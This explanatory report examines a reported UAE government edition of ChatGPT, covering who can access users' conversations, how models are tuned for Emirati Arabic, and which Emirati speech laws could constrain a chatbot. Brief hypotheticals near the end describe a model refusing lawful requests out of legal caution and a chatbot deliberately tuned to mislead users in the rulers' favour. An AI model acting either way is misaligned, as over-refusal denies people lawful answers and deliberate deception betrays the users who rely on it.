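A civil servant's employer can read her ChatGPT conversations. Organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise can retrieve message logs through a compliance service, and those logs include the PIN-protected locked chats that OpenAI introduced in October 2026. This access is normal for workplace software, and a department has legitimate reasons to check for leaks, but an official who asks a politically risky question leaves a record her superiors can read, even if the model answers frankly.

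OpenAI has to handle the same conversations to answer them. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* promises that business data is confidential and "entirely owned by you", and according to Dayanand the company does not train its models on such data by default. Abu Dhabi has similar terms for Machine-Readable Government, under which it owns the data and nobody uses it for training. However, neither ownership nor a limit on training prevents access, so an engineer at the supplier may be technically able to open a file that the customer owns.

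That ability depends partly on encryption. Dayanand reports that OpenAI encrypts customer data in storage and in transit, so a stolen disk would be unreadable without the key. The UAE announcements leave out who holds the keys. If the customer holds them, it can cut off access to stored conversations by withdrawing its key. If OpenAI holds them, a government could pressure OpenAI for the data. In either case, the system has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it, so encrypted storage alone does not protect the text while the model is answering.

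Who runs the machines therefore matters. G42 will provide the computing infrastructure for ADNOC's agents, according to Stanciuc. WAM says the food-import pilot uses GPUs in UAE data centres but doesn't name the operator. Good security design can prevent an operator's staff from seeing the data on servers they physically control, but neither OpenAI nor G42 described such safeguards when they announced the agreements.

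Emirati courts and police can also get data more easily when it is stored in the UAE, because they can go to a local data centre or office instead of asking for help from abroad. The country's main data-protection law, from 2021, gives little protection against the state, because it exempts government data and the public bodies that hold personal data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can also require an American company to hand over data that it controls, wherever the company stores it, including in the UAE.

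Official access is hardly a concern for the food-import pilot, since the government already has the importers' papers. The risk grows if ordinary people start using a government chatbot. They might tell it things a licence application wouldn't ask for, such as why they want to leave their employer, or ask what happens to people who criticise an official. The problem already arises with universities, since NYU Abu Dhabi and UAE University are among OpenAI's customers. If they choose local storage, their students' conversations will be stored in the UAE.

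### Why G42's part in this worries critics

Sheikh Tahnoon is both G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, so the company that may host the data and the officials most likely to want it answer to the same man. DarkMatter's reported spying adds to the worry, because G42 absorbed much of that company.

The best-known allegation concerns ToTok, a messaging app that became popular in the UAE in 2019, partly because the country blocked calls on rivals such as WhatsApp. That December the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati government was using ToTok to track its users' conversations, movements and contacts. Reporters then used company records to trace the app's ownership to G42. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores.

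ToTok's co-founder denied it was a spying tool, and the Emirati telecoms regulator said the country's laws prohibited unlawful interception. The American officials were anonymous and relied on intelligence that the public could not examine. The security researcher Patrick Wardle took the app apart and found no malware or backdoor, but he did not think this cleared it. Users had willingly given the app their contacts, location and messages, so whoever controlled its servers could get that data without breaking into their phones.

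The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, which receives everything its users type. Unlike with ToTok, however, OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and could lose business worldwide if customers stop trusting it. The ToTok affair is not evidence that G42 or the Emirati government has read any OpenAI customer's data, but it gives customers a reason to ask who operates the servers and who holds the encryption keys before they rely on a promise about where their data is stored. OpenAI's published rules are that its models should never be used for mass surveillance, but an official does not need a model to read stored conversations.

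## How is a model taught Emirati Arabic, and how well do models speak it?

Fluency in the local dialect is the least contentious part of what Semafor reported about the government version, and the easiest for outsiders to examine. OpenAI has not published how it tunes a model for a dialect, but researchers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Europe have described their own methods. Other papers measure how well existing models, including one of OpenAI's, handle Emirati Arabic.

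### Formal Arabic and Emirati Arabic

Arab countries share a formal written language, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Children learn it at school, and newspapers, courts and ministries use it, but almost everyone speaks a dialect in everyday conversation. Speakers of distant dialects, such as Moroccan and Emirati, can struggle to understand each other. Emirati Arabic is a Gulf dialect, close to those of Qatar and Bahrain.

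| English | MSA | Emirati Arabic | Emirati, word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| How are you? (to a woman) | *kayfa ḥāluki?* | *shḥālich?* | what-condition-your |
| He said he will come tomorrow | *qāla innahu sa-yaʾtī ghadan* | *gāl b-iyī bāchir* | he-said will-he-come tomorrow |
| I want to go to the bank now | *urīdu an adhhaba ilā l-maṣrifi l-ān* | *abā asīr il-bank alḥīn* | I-want I-go the-bank now |
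| This paper is not mine | *hādhihi l-waraqatu laysat lī* | *hal-warga mub ḥaggī* | this-paper not belonging-to-me |

Emiratis often say *g* where MSA has *q*, so *qāla* ("he said") becomes *gāl*. They also often change *k* to *ch*, as in the ending of *shḥālich*, and *j* to *y*. Many everyday words are different too, including those for "want", "go" and "now".

The grammar differs too. Emirati speakers drop the case endings of MSA and put two verbs side by side ("I want I go") without the linking word *an*. They mark the future with the prefix *b-*, which usually marks the present in Syrian or Egyptian Arabic. A model that confuses the dialects could therefore turn "he will come" into "he comes".

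The gap between Emirati and MSA is much smaller in technical writing. For *DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (2025), Altakrori, Habash and colleagues had translators put 3,135 exam questions into five dialects and MSA. In the Emirati version of "Do traits change with age?", the translator kept the formal question word *hal*, and the only clearly dialectal word in the four answers is *shwayy* ("a little"). Of all the distinct words in the Emirati and MSA versions of the exam, 61 percent appear in both, compared with 41 percent for Moroccan and MSA.

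### Why there is so little Emirati text

Only about a million of the UAE's more than ten million residents are citizens, and they do most of their formal writing in Modern Standard Arabic or English. They use dialect in speech and private messages, which developers can't easily collect. Some of those messages are in Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits, in which *alḥīn* ("now") might appear as "al7een".

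Emirati Arabic also has no fixed spelling. The last sound of *shḥālich* doesn't exist in MSA, so some people write it with the Arabic letter for *j*, some with the letter for *k*, and others with a Persian letter. Readers recognise all three spellings immediately, but a language model receives them as different strings and has fewer examples of each to learn from.

Data cleaning removes some of the dialect text that exists. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on how MBZUAI and its partners adapted the K2 Horizon models to Arabic, describes an offensive-word filter that matched fragments of ordinary words, such as *zabūn* ("customer"). Correcting the filter restored 76 percent of the dialect documents it had removed. The default filters would also have deleted the entire Arabizi collection because it contains hardly any Arabic letters.

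### Collecting and labelling examples

To teach an already trained model a dialect, developers first need pairs of requests and good answers. An Emirati example might contain a question about renewing a driving licence, an answer in natural Emirati, and a label naming the dialect. The label lets developers balance the dialects in the collection and, in some methods, lets users switch the dialect on and off.

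People or other models can write these records. *Jais 3* relied heavily on models because there was far too little natural Arabic text. In its main training stage, 19 percent of the material came from web text and literature, and 44 percent came from translated or synthetic sources. For the dialect portion, one model translated English conversations into the target dialect, Jais 2 wrote a second version, and a judge model scored both for dialect accuracy, meaning and naturalness. A later stage added 1.37 million questions and answers about the 22 Arab League countries, mostly in each country's own dialect.

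This method is cheap but somewhat circular. If the models that write the examples use a Saudi word where an Emirati would not, and the judge model has learned from similar text, the error goes into the training data. Human translators can make the same mistake. Altakrori and colleagues checked their questions and found that some of the Emirati translations favoured Saudi words. On a sample scored from 1 to 5, Emirati was the only dialect to average below 4, at 3.94, and the translators had to revise that set.

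A project like the government version would therefore need Emirati speakers to write examples, or at least correct them. G42 can presumably find these speakers more easily than OpenAI can, which may be one of its more useful contributions.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Once the examples exist, engineers can start supervised fine-tuning. They show the model a request, compare its predictions with the sample answer one fragment at a time, and adjust its weights (its parameters) to make that answer more likely. For a request x and an answer with N fragments y₁ to y_N, the training minimises

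L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct fragment, given the request and the answer so far. Suppose the next word should be *alḥīn*, but the model assigns it a probability of 2 percent and the formal *al-ān* a higher one. *Alḥīn* then adds −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, to the sum. If training raises its probability to 50 percent, it adds only about 0.7. Over thousands of examples, the model becomes more likely to use Emirati words in the contexts where the examples use them.

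Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory and produces a complete second copy of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that many researchers use. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 65,536 weights, so the engineers train 131,072 weights, or 0.78 percent of the number in W. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the correction can alter every weight in W. But it can't alter them independently, because each row of the correction is a combination of the same 16 rows of A.

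This count is only an illustration, since OpenAI has not said whether it uses LoRA or, if so, at what rank and on which parts of the model. The method would suit a company with many national customers, which could keep one shared model and store a small correction for each country.

### How this compares with Semafor's account

LoRA would fit Semafor's phrase "new layers", since B and A are new components beside the existing weights. It would also fit the remark by Albergotti's source that small tweaks make better use of dialect samples from pre-training. A small correction is poorly suited to storing a whole dialect's vocabulary, but it can make a model choose words that it has already learned and rarely uses. But ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights could have the same effect, so Semafor's description doesn't show which method was used.

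The Jais 3 team took a heavier approach, continuing to pre-train K2 Horizon on 201.5 billion tokens (fragments of text) and updating every weight. Three quarters of the tokens came from the team's Arabic collection. For the largest model, this took 76,900 GPU-hours, or about $230,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, and the extra text was roughly 1.3 percent of the amount originally used to pre-train it. Average scores on Arabic tests rose by 9 to 35 points across the six model sizes.

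The figures for Jais 3 show a middle course between small tweaks and training from scratch, and a company of OpenAI's size could afford it even if its models are many times larger than Jais 3. This approach would make sense if OpenAI's models had seen too little Emirati text for small tweaks to work.

### Preference tuning and checks on other skills

Fine-tuning on sample answers teaches a model what a good answer looks like, but not which of two plausible answers is better. For that, developers collect comparisons. An Emirati reader might see two replies to the same question, both correct, and reject the one that reads like a newspaper or slips into Saudi usage. One common method, direct preference optimisation, then minimises

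−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

The reader preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻. Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the model before this stage. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

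Published Arabic projects have not necessarily used the preference stage for dialect. In *Jais 3*, its purpose was to stop the models from repeating the same text until they ran out of space. It cut the average rate of such loops from 13.8 to 1.2 percent in a test designed to provoke them. The last stage rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code, grammatical analysis, vowel-mark placement and instruction following, all of which a program can check. Dialect tuning depends more on human judgement because no program can reliably check whether a sentence sounds Emirati.

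Every round of training can also damage skills the model already had, which is called forgetting. To limit this, the Jais 3 team mixed in replay, which is text from the original model's training. The team tried 10, 25 and 50 percent replay and chose 25 percent as the best balance between learning Arabic and keeping existing skills. It also cites earlier research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. LoRA limits how much a model can change but doesn't rule out either problem.

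Before releasing a dialect version, a developer would repeat its usual tests of English, reasoning, code and refusals. For a government customer, the most important test may be of formal Arabic, because a chatbot trained to answer in casual Emirati might use a dialect word such as *alḥīn* ("now") in a draft regulation.

### Two published experiments

The closest published parallel to a small dialect adjustment comes from Saudi Arabia. *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (Barmandah, 2025) used LoRA to tune ALLaM, a Saudi model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,466 synthetic pairs of requests and answers. Half were in Najdi, the dialect of central Saudi Arabia, and half in Hijazi, from the west. The study held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained two versions at rank 32, one with a tag naming the dialect before each request and one without.

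| | Before tuning | Tuned without tags | Tuned with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that a classifier labelled Gulf Arabic | 47.97% | 80.50% | 84.21% |
| Average probability the classifier gave to MSA | 32.63% | 9.26% | 6.21% |
| Similarity of answers to one another (0 to 1) | 0.017 | 0.600 | 0.660 |

A few thousand examples moved the model a long way from formal Arabic, and the tags helped a little more. The small number needed suggests the model had already learned much of the dialect, as Albergotti's source said of OpenAI's models. But the tuned models' answers also became much more alike, as the last row shows. Their word pairs became more varied, which suggests the opposite, but a model that has learned to reuse a few dialect phrases could produce both results.

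The classifier also labels text as Gulf Arabic too readily. It has one label for all Gulf Arabic and none for Hijazi, which most linguists would not count as a Gulf dialect. Barmandah also asked native Saudi speakers to rate answers from 1 to 5, and converted the averages to percentages so that 5 became 100. His best model scored 69 percent for correct dialect. AceGPT, an existing Arabic model that he had not tuned, scored 29 percent, even though the classifier had labelled 68 percent of its answers Gulf Arabic. The tuned model's gain is probably real, but the classifier's percentages are weak evidence of whether a local reader would find the text natural.

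*Maastricht University at AMIYA* (Alali and Issam, 2026) describes an entry to AMIYA, a shared task in which teams adapt models to Arabic dialects. The team tuned Jais 2 separately for Moroccan, Syrian and Saudi. For each dialect, they trained one LoRA correction on plain dialect sentences and another on translations to and from English, then merged the two. They had the model write 20 candidate answers to each request and kept the one with the highest automatic score for dialect.

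Their Moroccan results show the effect of each step. The dialect score is the product of two numbers: how far a text departs from Modern Standard Arabic, and a classifier's score for the requested dialect. The translation score measures how closely the characters in the model's output match a reference translation.

| Version of Jais 2 | Dialect score | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.18 | 0.31 |
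| Tuned on dialect sentences | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Tuned on translations | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Both corrections merged | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Merged, keeping the most dialectal of 20 answers | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Training on dialect sentences mostly improved style, while training on translations mostly improved accuracy. Merging recovered much of both, but pushing harder for dialect then reduced accuracy somewhat. A Llama model with the same training was a more extreme case in Syrian, scoring 0.78 for dialect and only 0.14 for translation, apparently because it had learned to sound Syrian without preserving the meaning.

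The entry had the highest official dialect scores of any team for Syrian and Saudi, but Alali and Issam had selected answers by the same measure that the organisers used to score them, which makes a high score easier to get. Human judges gave the Saudi version 1.12 for adequacy and 2.38 for fluency, below the Moroccan version's 1.97 and 3.37. The team had only 1,000 Saudi translation pairs, all from video games, compared with 120,600 for Syrian. A project for Emirati would start with similarly little data.

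### Understanding Emirati

Understanding a dialect is easier than writing it, because a reader can often guess an unfamiliar word from its context. Altakrori and colleagues tested understanding in 19 open-weight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 15,675 exam questions across five dialects and 32 subjects, from astronomy to law. Guessing would get 25 percent of the questions right.

On average, the models answered 49.8 percent of questions correctly in Emirati, 51.9 percent in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and 62.8 percent in English. Scores therefore fell about eleven points from English to MSA, but only two more from MSA to Emirati. Of the five dialects, the models did best in Emirati and worst in Moroccan, at 45.0 percent. A larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Jais 2, scored 68.8 percent in Emirati and 70.7 percent in MSA. The gap between MSA and Emirati is small partly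 because of the subject matter, since an Emirati question about virology contains mostly formal words.

The same models identified only 5.8 percent of the Emirati questions when asked whether each question was in MSA or one of the five dialects. Guessing would have identified 16.7 percent. Naming the dialect in the prompt lowered the average score on Emirati questions by 2.3 points, the largest drop of any dialect. Small models answering exam questions are very different from ChatGPT, but the result suggests that a system message such as "the user writes in Emirati Arabic" won't necessarily improve the answers.

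*Alyah*, a benchmark from the Technology Innovation Institute, tests only Emirati Arabic. Its designers argue that a model can do well on formal news text and still misunderstand a greeting, an idiom or a short anecdote in dialect. According to Altakrori and colleagues, the benchmark has 1,173 items from native speakers, including figurative expressions and rules of etiquette.

Models may struggle more with Emirati customs than with the language. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (May 2026), Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues tested models on short conversations from 13 Arab countries, including 283 set in the UAE. Local speakers edited each conversation in MSA and rewrote it in dialect, and the model had to pick the culturally fitting reply from three options. On conversations about specifically Emirati customs, the best small Arabic model they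 tested scored 66.7 percent in dialect and 65.7 percent in MSA. On the other UAE conversations, it scored 82.6 percent in dialect. Its score on Emirati customs was nearly the same in dialect and MSA, so more dialect training alone would probably not have raised it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did far better than the small models. Across all 13 countries, it chose the right reply 94.8 percent of the time in dialect and 94.3 percent in MSA. By this measure, OpenAI had largely solved the problem of understanding Arabic dialects when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months before Semafor's story.

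### Writing Emirati

The same paper also tested writing. A judge model gave GPT-5's translations of the UAE conversations from MSA into Emirati an average of 4.48 out of 5, and its translations from Emirati into MSA 4.75. The Emirati translations preserved the meaning almost perfectly but were weakest on correct use of the dialect, at 4.55. ALLaM, the best of the small Arabic models at this task, scored 3.19 for correct dialect.

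These marks are probably too high, because GPT-5 itself was the judge. Across the 13 countries, it gave its own dialect translations 4.53 and the native speakers' versions only 3.86. The native speakers may have made some mistakes, but they are unlikely to have written their own dialects that much worse than the model did.

Al Kautsar and colleagues compared the judge's marks with human ratings in four dialects, including Emirati. For GPT-5's translations into Emirati, the two differed by only 0.04 points on meaning but by 0.76 on fluency, a larger gap than for Moroccan, Egyptian or Lebanese. The paper does not give the direction of the difference, but the judge's average mark for fluency in Emirati was 4.67, near the top of the scale, so the human raters probably gave lower marks.

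In a third test, models had to continue a conversation in dialect. In one conversation, two Emirati men discussed Eid, the Muslim festival. GPT-5's reply includes *shū rāyak ʿugb ṣalāt il-ʿīd nmurr ʿala byūt ir-rabʿ*, or "how about we stop by our friends' houses after the Eid prayer". *ʿUgb* ("after") and *rabʿ* ("friends") are typical Gulf words, where MSA would have *baʿda* and *aṣdiqāʾ*. The reply is more colloquial than the conversation it continues, which is nearly all formal Arabic although the dataset labels it Emirati. The researchers acknowledge that some of their dialect text still follows the MSA original too closely.

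An automatic language detector labelled this reply Najdi, a Saudi dialect. It counted none of GPT-5's UAE replies as correct, but that result reflects the detector's labels more than GPT-5's writing, because the detector has no category for Emirati alone and the boundary between Emirati and neighbouring Saudi speech is blurred. GPT-5 can write Gulf Arabic on request, but it is still unclear whether an Emirati would think the writer was from the UAE, or from Riyadh or Doha. Fine-tuning with local speakers could help most with this.

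GPT-5 is no longer one of OpenAI's best models, but no Emirati scores for its successors appear to have been published. The successors probably speak Emirati at least as well as GPT-5, though a model can improve at mathematics or coding without becoming more fluent in a small dialect.

### Do civil servants need it?

Most official writing in the UAE is in formal Arabic or English. An official who wants a summary of a tender or a reply to another ministry has no use for a chatbot that answers in Emirati, and might find it embarrassing. If the government version is only for internal use, the ability to write in dialect looks like a minor feature.

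Understanding dialect is more useful. Residents may complain in dialect, staff may type requests the way they speak, and meeting transcripts will contain a good deal of it. TII's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard* mentions medical records that mix formal and dialectal language as one use for its Arabic model. But the country also has large communities of Egyptians, Syrians, Jordanians and others, so a complaints office would need a model that handles their dialects too.

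The case for writing in Emirati is stronger if the public uses the chatbot. Some older citizens may be more comfortable with dialect than with formal Arabic, especially in a spoken service. Written tests like these don't measure how well a model recognises or pronounces Emirati speech. But citizens are about a tenth of the population, and most other residents would be better served in English, Hindi, Urdu or another Arabic dialect. The appeal of an Emirati chatbot may have more to do with national identity than with practical need.

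Dialect alone is a weak reason to build a separate ChatGPT. A model from 2025 could already understand Emirati well and write passable Gulf Arabic when asked, without special training. A system message and some well-chosen examples might give officials most of what they need, and a small round of fine-tuning could correct the model's use of Saudi words.

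## What speech does UAE law forbid, and how would that bind a chatbot?

Semafor reported that the government version would account for Emirati limits on speech, but did not say which ones. The main limits come from a cybercrime law, the penal code and a media law, none of which mentions language models. Most of the offences concern publishing, so they affect a chatbot for the public much more than one that answers civil servants in private.

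### The criminal offences

The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) is the main law on online speech. The UAE government's penal code, *Federal Law by Decree No. (31) of 2021* (2021), covers speech in any medium. Both took effect in January 2022, and a court can apply the penal code's penalty where it is heavier. Fines are in dirhams (AED), and AED 500,000 is about $136,000.

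| Subject | What the law punishes | Penalty | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president | Mocking, insulting or damaging his reputation or dignity | 15 to 25 years and a fine | Penal code |
| The state, its institutions, founding leaders and public figures | Publishing material online to mock them or damage their reputation | Up to 5 years and up to AED 500,000 | Cybercrime |
| The political system | Publishing ideas that aim at overthrowing it or protest against its "basic principles" | Life | Cybercrime |
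| False news | False or misleading reports, or reports "contrary to what has been announced officially" | At least 1 year and AED 100,000, doubled in a crisis | Cybercrime |
| Foreign countries | Publishing material that offends them | At least 6 months, AED 100,000 to 500,000, or both | Cybercrime |
| Religion | Offending Islam, insulting another monotheistic religion, or promoting "sins" | Prison, AED 250,000 to 1 million, or both; up to 7 years in serious cases | Cybercrime |
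| Public morals | Obscene material and anything else that violates public morals | Prison, AED 250,000 to 500,000, or both | Cybercrime |

The penal code's offence of insulting the president also protects the vice president, the rulers of the seven emirates, their crown princes and their deputies. On that wording, it protects G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, because he is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi. Another article punishes publicly declaring hostility to the state or disloyalty to its leaders with 3 to 15 years in prison.

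Truth is only a partial defence. Under the penal code, proving an allegation about a public servant's official conduct is a defence to libel, but the articles on mocking the state contain no such exception. An accurate report that contradicts a mistaken official announcement could also count as false news.

The cybercrime law treats the political offences, false news and offending a foreign country as crimes against state security. Under the penal code, a foreigner convicted of one must leave the country after serving the sentence. This is a serious threat because about nine in ten residents are foreigners. Prosecutors can instead settle some of these cases for a payment, including those for false news and mocking the state.

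### The media standards

The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* requires everyone who works in media to respect the system of government and the state's policies at home and abroad, and to avoid anything that might harm its foreign relations. *Cabinet Resolution No. (68) of 2024* adds a ban on glorifying groups with "destructive" political or ideological tendencies.

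The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* sets fines for each breach. A committee of three to seven media specialists assigns each breach one of four levels of severity, taking into account the content's political, economic and social impact. Repeating a breach within a year can double the fine.

| What the content does | Lowest fine (AED) | Highest fine (AED) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespects God, Islam or other beliefs | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
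| Disrespects the system of government, its symbols or institutions | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Disrespects the state's domestic or foreign policies | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Undermines the legal, economic, judicial or security system | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| Undermines society's prevailing values | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Spreads false news | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The maximum fine for disrespecting a state policy is five times the maximum for false news. Breaching the standards can also be a crime, because the cybercrime law allows a prison sentence of up to a year for anyone who runs a website or account and posts content that violates them.

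Regulators enforce the standards. In August 2026 the National Media Authority took legal action against two people over a livestream that it said violated national identity and cultural values (Ata, *Advertiser permit suspended for three months over offensive online content*).

The closest thing to a rule on AI-generated content is a September 2025 statement by the UAE Media Council. The council said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval violates the content standards, according to Aletihad, which carried the state news agency's text. The National's *UAE warns against use of AI to depict public figures* (2025) describes the statement as a warning. The council was interpreting existing standards, not creating a new offence. "Depict" most naturally means images, video and imitated voices, but a regulator might also apply it to text, such as an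 invented speech by the president.

A month later the government introduced a policy requiring candidates for the Federal National Council, the national advisory assembly, to disclose and register the AI tools they use in their campaigns, according to International IDEA's *United Arab Emirates* (2025). The next election is due by October 2027.

### Homosexuality

The penal code punishes consensual sex between adult men with at least six months in prison. The same article covers consensual sex between a man and a woman, which in practice means sex outside marriage. Prosecutors can bring a case under it only if a husband or guardian complains, and that person can end the case by withdrawing the complaint. The article does not mention sex between women.

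The government amended the code in December 2025 (Aletihad, *UAE Government issues Federal Decree-Law amending certain provisions*, 2025). Arabian Business' *UAE introduces stricter penalties for sexual offences involving minors and prostitution* describes the changes as mainly about those two subjects, but they may also have affected the article on consenting adults.

Neither the cybercrime law nor the media law mentions homosexuality, and the penal code's chapters on religion and sexual offences contain no specific offence of promoting or discussing it. Prosecutors would have to rely on broader offences, such as promoting sin or violating public morals. There is a good argument that a chatbot promotes nothing when it explains the law or describes the debate over gay rights in other countries. Encouraging a young man to come out, or arguing that the law is unjust, would be riskier. Press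 accounts of a planned ban on all discussion of homosexuality therefore went further than both the law and Semafor's report.

### How the authorities use these laws

The UAE government's *Law on Combatting Rumours and Cybercrimes* presents the cybercrime law as protection against problems including fraud, attacks on official websites, invasions of privacy and the spread of rumours. The war with Iran strengthened the case against rumours. In September 2026 Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, said the country had treated fake news as a security threat during the war, and warned that AI could help turn misinformation into a weapon (Al Shouk, 2026, *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*).

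In July 2026 people reported hearing blasts in Dubai's Business Bay district. The authorities denied that any had occurred and widened an investigation into the reports, according to The National's *UAE widens investigation into false reports of explosions in Dubai* (2026). Iranian attacks had damaged data centres in the country that March, so a false report could easily have caused panic. But a law against false reports also discourages people from reporting a real explosion before officials confirm it.

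The penal code allows the death penalty for deliberately spreading false or "tendentious" news in wartime if it causes panic or weakens the state's morale. Public warnings usually mention lighter penalties. In October 2026 an official campaign warned of jail and fines of up to AED 500,000 for online insults, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE warns online insults and defamation can lead to fines* (2026). Ali's *Sharjah Police warn of Dh100,000 fine, jail for spreading fake news* reports that police in Sharjah told residents the same month to check posts before forwarding them.

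The best-known political cases are two mass trials. In March 2011, more than 130 Emiratis signed a petition asking for a fully elected parliament with real legislative powers. Two years later the authorities tried 94 people, some of them signatories, on charges of founding an organisation that aimed to seize power. The court convicted 69 of them. A second trial began in December 2023 with more than 80 defendants, many of them still in prison after the first. In July 2024 the court sentenced 43 defendants to life in prison and ten others to between 10 and 15 years.

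The state news agency, WAM, described those defendants as leaders and members of a terrorist organisation that had planned violence of the kind seen in other Arab countries. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International called them peaceful critics and rights defenders, and said the second trial largely repeated the first. UN human rights experts criticised the new terrorism charges. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention had already found that 61 people from the first trial were arbitrarily detained.

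The charges in these trials concerned organisations, so the case of Ahmed Mansoor is a better guide to the penalty for a single post. In 2018 a court sentenced Mansoor, a human rights activist who had signed the 2011 petition, to ten years for insulting the "status and prestige" of the UAE and its symbols on social media. The judges applied an earlier cybercrime law, but the current one has a very similar offence. Mansoor was also a defendant in the second mass trial and received another 15 years.

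### Who answers for a chatbot's reply?

Suppose a resident hears a loud bang and asks a chatbot whether there has been an explosion in Business Bay. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, and she posts its answer online.

A user who shares a chatbot's false answer is the easiest person to prosecute. The cybercrime law punishes people who recirculate false news as well as those who start it, and its article on false news does not require them to know that it is false. Under the penal code, people are liable for mistakes as well as deliberate acts unless the offence requires intent. The user could plead a reasonable mistake, but this defence requires "a real effort of search and investigation", and asking a chatbot may not be enough.

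If she had only read the answer, she would probably have committed no offence, because she would not have announced or circulated anything. The media law also excludes private correspondence. There are exceptions, though:

- The cybercrime law punishes people who download material from terrorist groups' websites, or return to those sites to view it. This article predates ChatGPT, and a 2024 decree-law amended it, as HAS Law Firm's *Combating Rumors and Cybercrimes* notes.
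- It also punishes giving any organisation unauthorised information that would harm the state's reputation. An official who pasted an embarrassing unpublished report into global ChatGPT could fall under this article, even if nobody outside OpenAI saw it.

OpenAI's legal position is less clear. The law makes it an offence to create or modify an automated program, which it calls an e-robot, with the intention of spreading false information, so an ordinary chatbot error would not qualify. A chatbot deliberately tuned to mislead people in the rulers' favour would fit the wording better, although the state is unlikely to prosecute its own supplier. Companies can also be fined up to AED 5 million for crimes by their representatives or agents, but the code appears to mean people acting for the company, not software.

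A more realistic risk for OpenAI is an order to remove content. The authorities can order a service to take down "illegal content", which includes anything that would reduce public confidence in a government body's work. The fine for refusing is AED 300,000 to 1 million. The recipient has three working days to object and can then appeal to a court, which hears the case in private and makes a final decision. A contract or code of conduct does not excuse a refusal, so OpenAI could not rely on its own published rules. The law can apply to acts abroad that harm the UAE's interests or residents, and the attorney general can order internet providers to block a foreign website.

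These orders suit a social media post, which stays in one place until somebody deletes it. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so deleting the mistaken reply about Business Bay would not stop it from repeating the mistake to someone else. To comply fully, OpenAI would have to change how the model answers a whole class of questions. It is uncertain whether the authorities could demand that, because the law's definition of an online intermediary lists social networks and search engines followed by "etc.", which may or may not cover chatbots.

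A government body that runs a chatbot faces the least legal risk. The penal code exempts government agencies and public corporations from criminal liability, and protects officials who follow a lawful order or apply the law in good faith. The media law exempts government platforms from licensing, but its content standards still apply to their digital media. G42 might claim the exemption for public corporations, but too little about its ownership has been disclosed to tell whether it would qualify. An official who misuses the chatbot has less protection, because the cybercrime law treats committing an offence at work as an aggravating circumstance.

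The law therefore gives little reason to restrict what an internal government version says. Its answers would go to one official at a time, and the agency running it could not be prosecuted. If it refused to discuss the rulers critically, that would mostly be the customer's choice. The legal argument for restrictions is stronger for a chatbot on a ministry's public website, and stronger still for global ChatGPT, whose owner has no exemption.

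### One question in detail

A resident might ask a public chatbot whether the UAE permits political parties, and why. The parts of a full answer carry different legal risks.

| Part of the answer | Rules that might apply | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| There are no legal parties. An electoral college, whose members the rulers choose, elects half of the Federal National Council, and the rulers appoint the rest. | Hardly any, since officials say the same | Low |
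| The penal code punishes people who run unlicensed associations for illicit purposes. | Hardly any, since this restates the law | Low |
| Supporters of the system say that parties would divide a small federation along tribal or religious lines. | The standard on tribal and sectarian strife, if the wording is careless | Low |
| Critics say the rulers forbid parties to keep power for themselves. | Mocking or damaging the reputation of the state; disrespecting the system of government | Medium |
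| The state imprisoned people who had asked for an elected parliament, after trials that UN experts criticised. | False news, because it contradicts the official account; undermining the judicial system | High |
| The country should allow parties, and this is how to start one. | Protesting against the system's basic principles; promoting a banned organisation | Very high |

The ratings are estimates, because courts have not ruled on a chatbot's answer to this question. By these estimates, the law allows a reasonably good answer about whether political parties exist, but a full explanation of why they don't would be risky. The penal code's articles on associations don't mention parties by name, so even a cautious model could explain the legal position without calling it a simple ban.

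### Why vague offences make poor rules for a model

To restrict a chatbot, engineers need rules about which answers to avoid, or examples of acceptable and unacceptable ones. Emirati law is a poor source for either, because many of its offences depend on more than the wording of a statement. For example, an accurate, polite statement that a ministry missed its deadline could reduce public confidence in the ministry, depending on who reads it and what else is happening that week.

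Other offences depend on intent. A student and a satirist could ask for the same list of a ruler's failed projects, but only the satirist would publish it "with the intention of mocking" him. Because the requests are identical, the model could either refuse both, which would deny the student a lawful answer, or answer both and risk helping with an offence.

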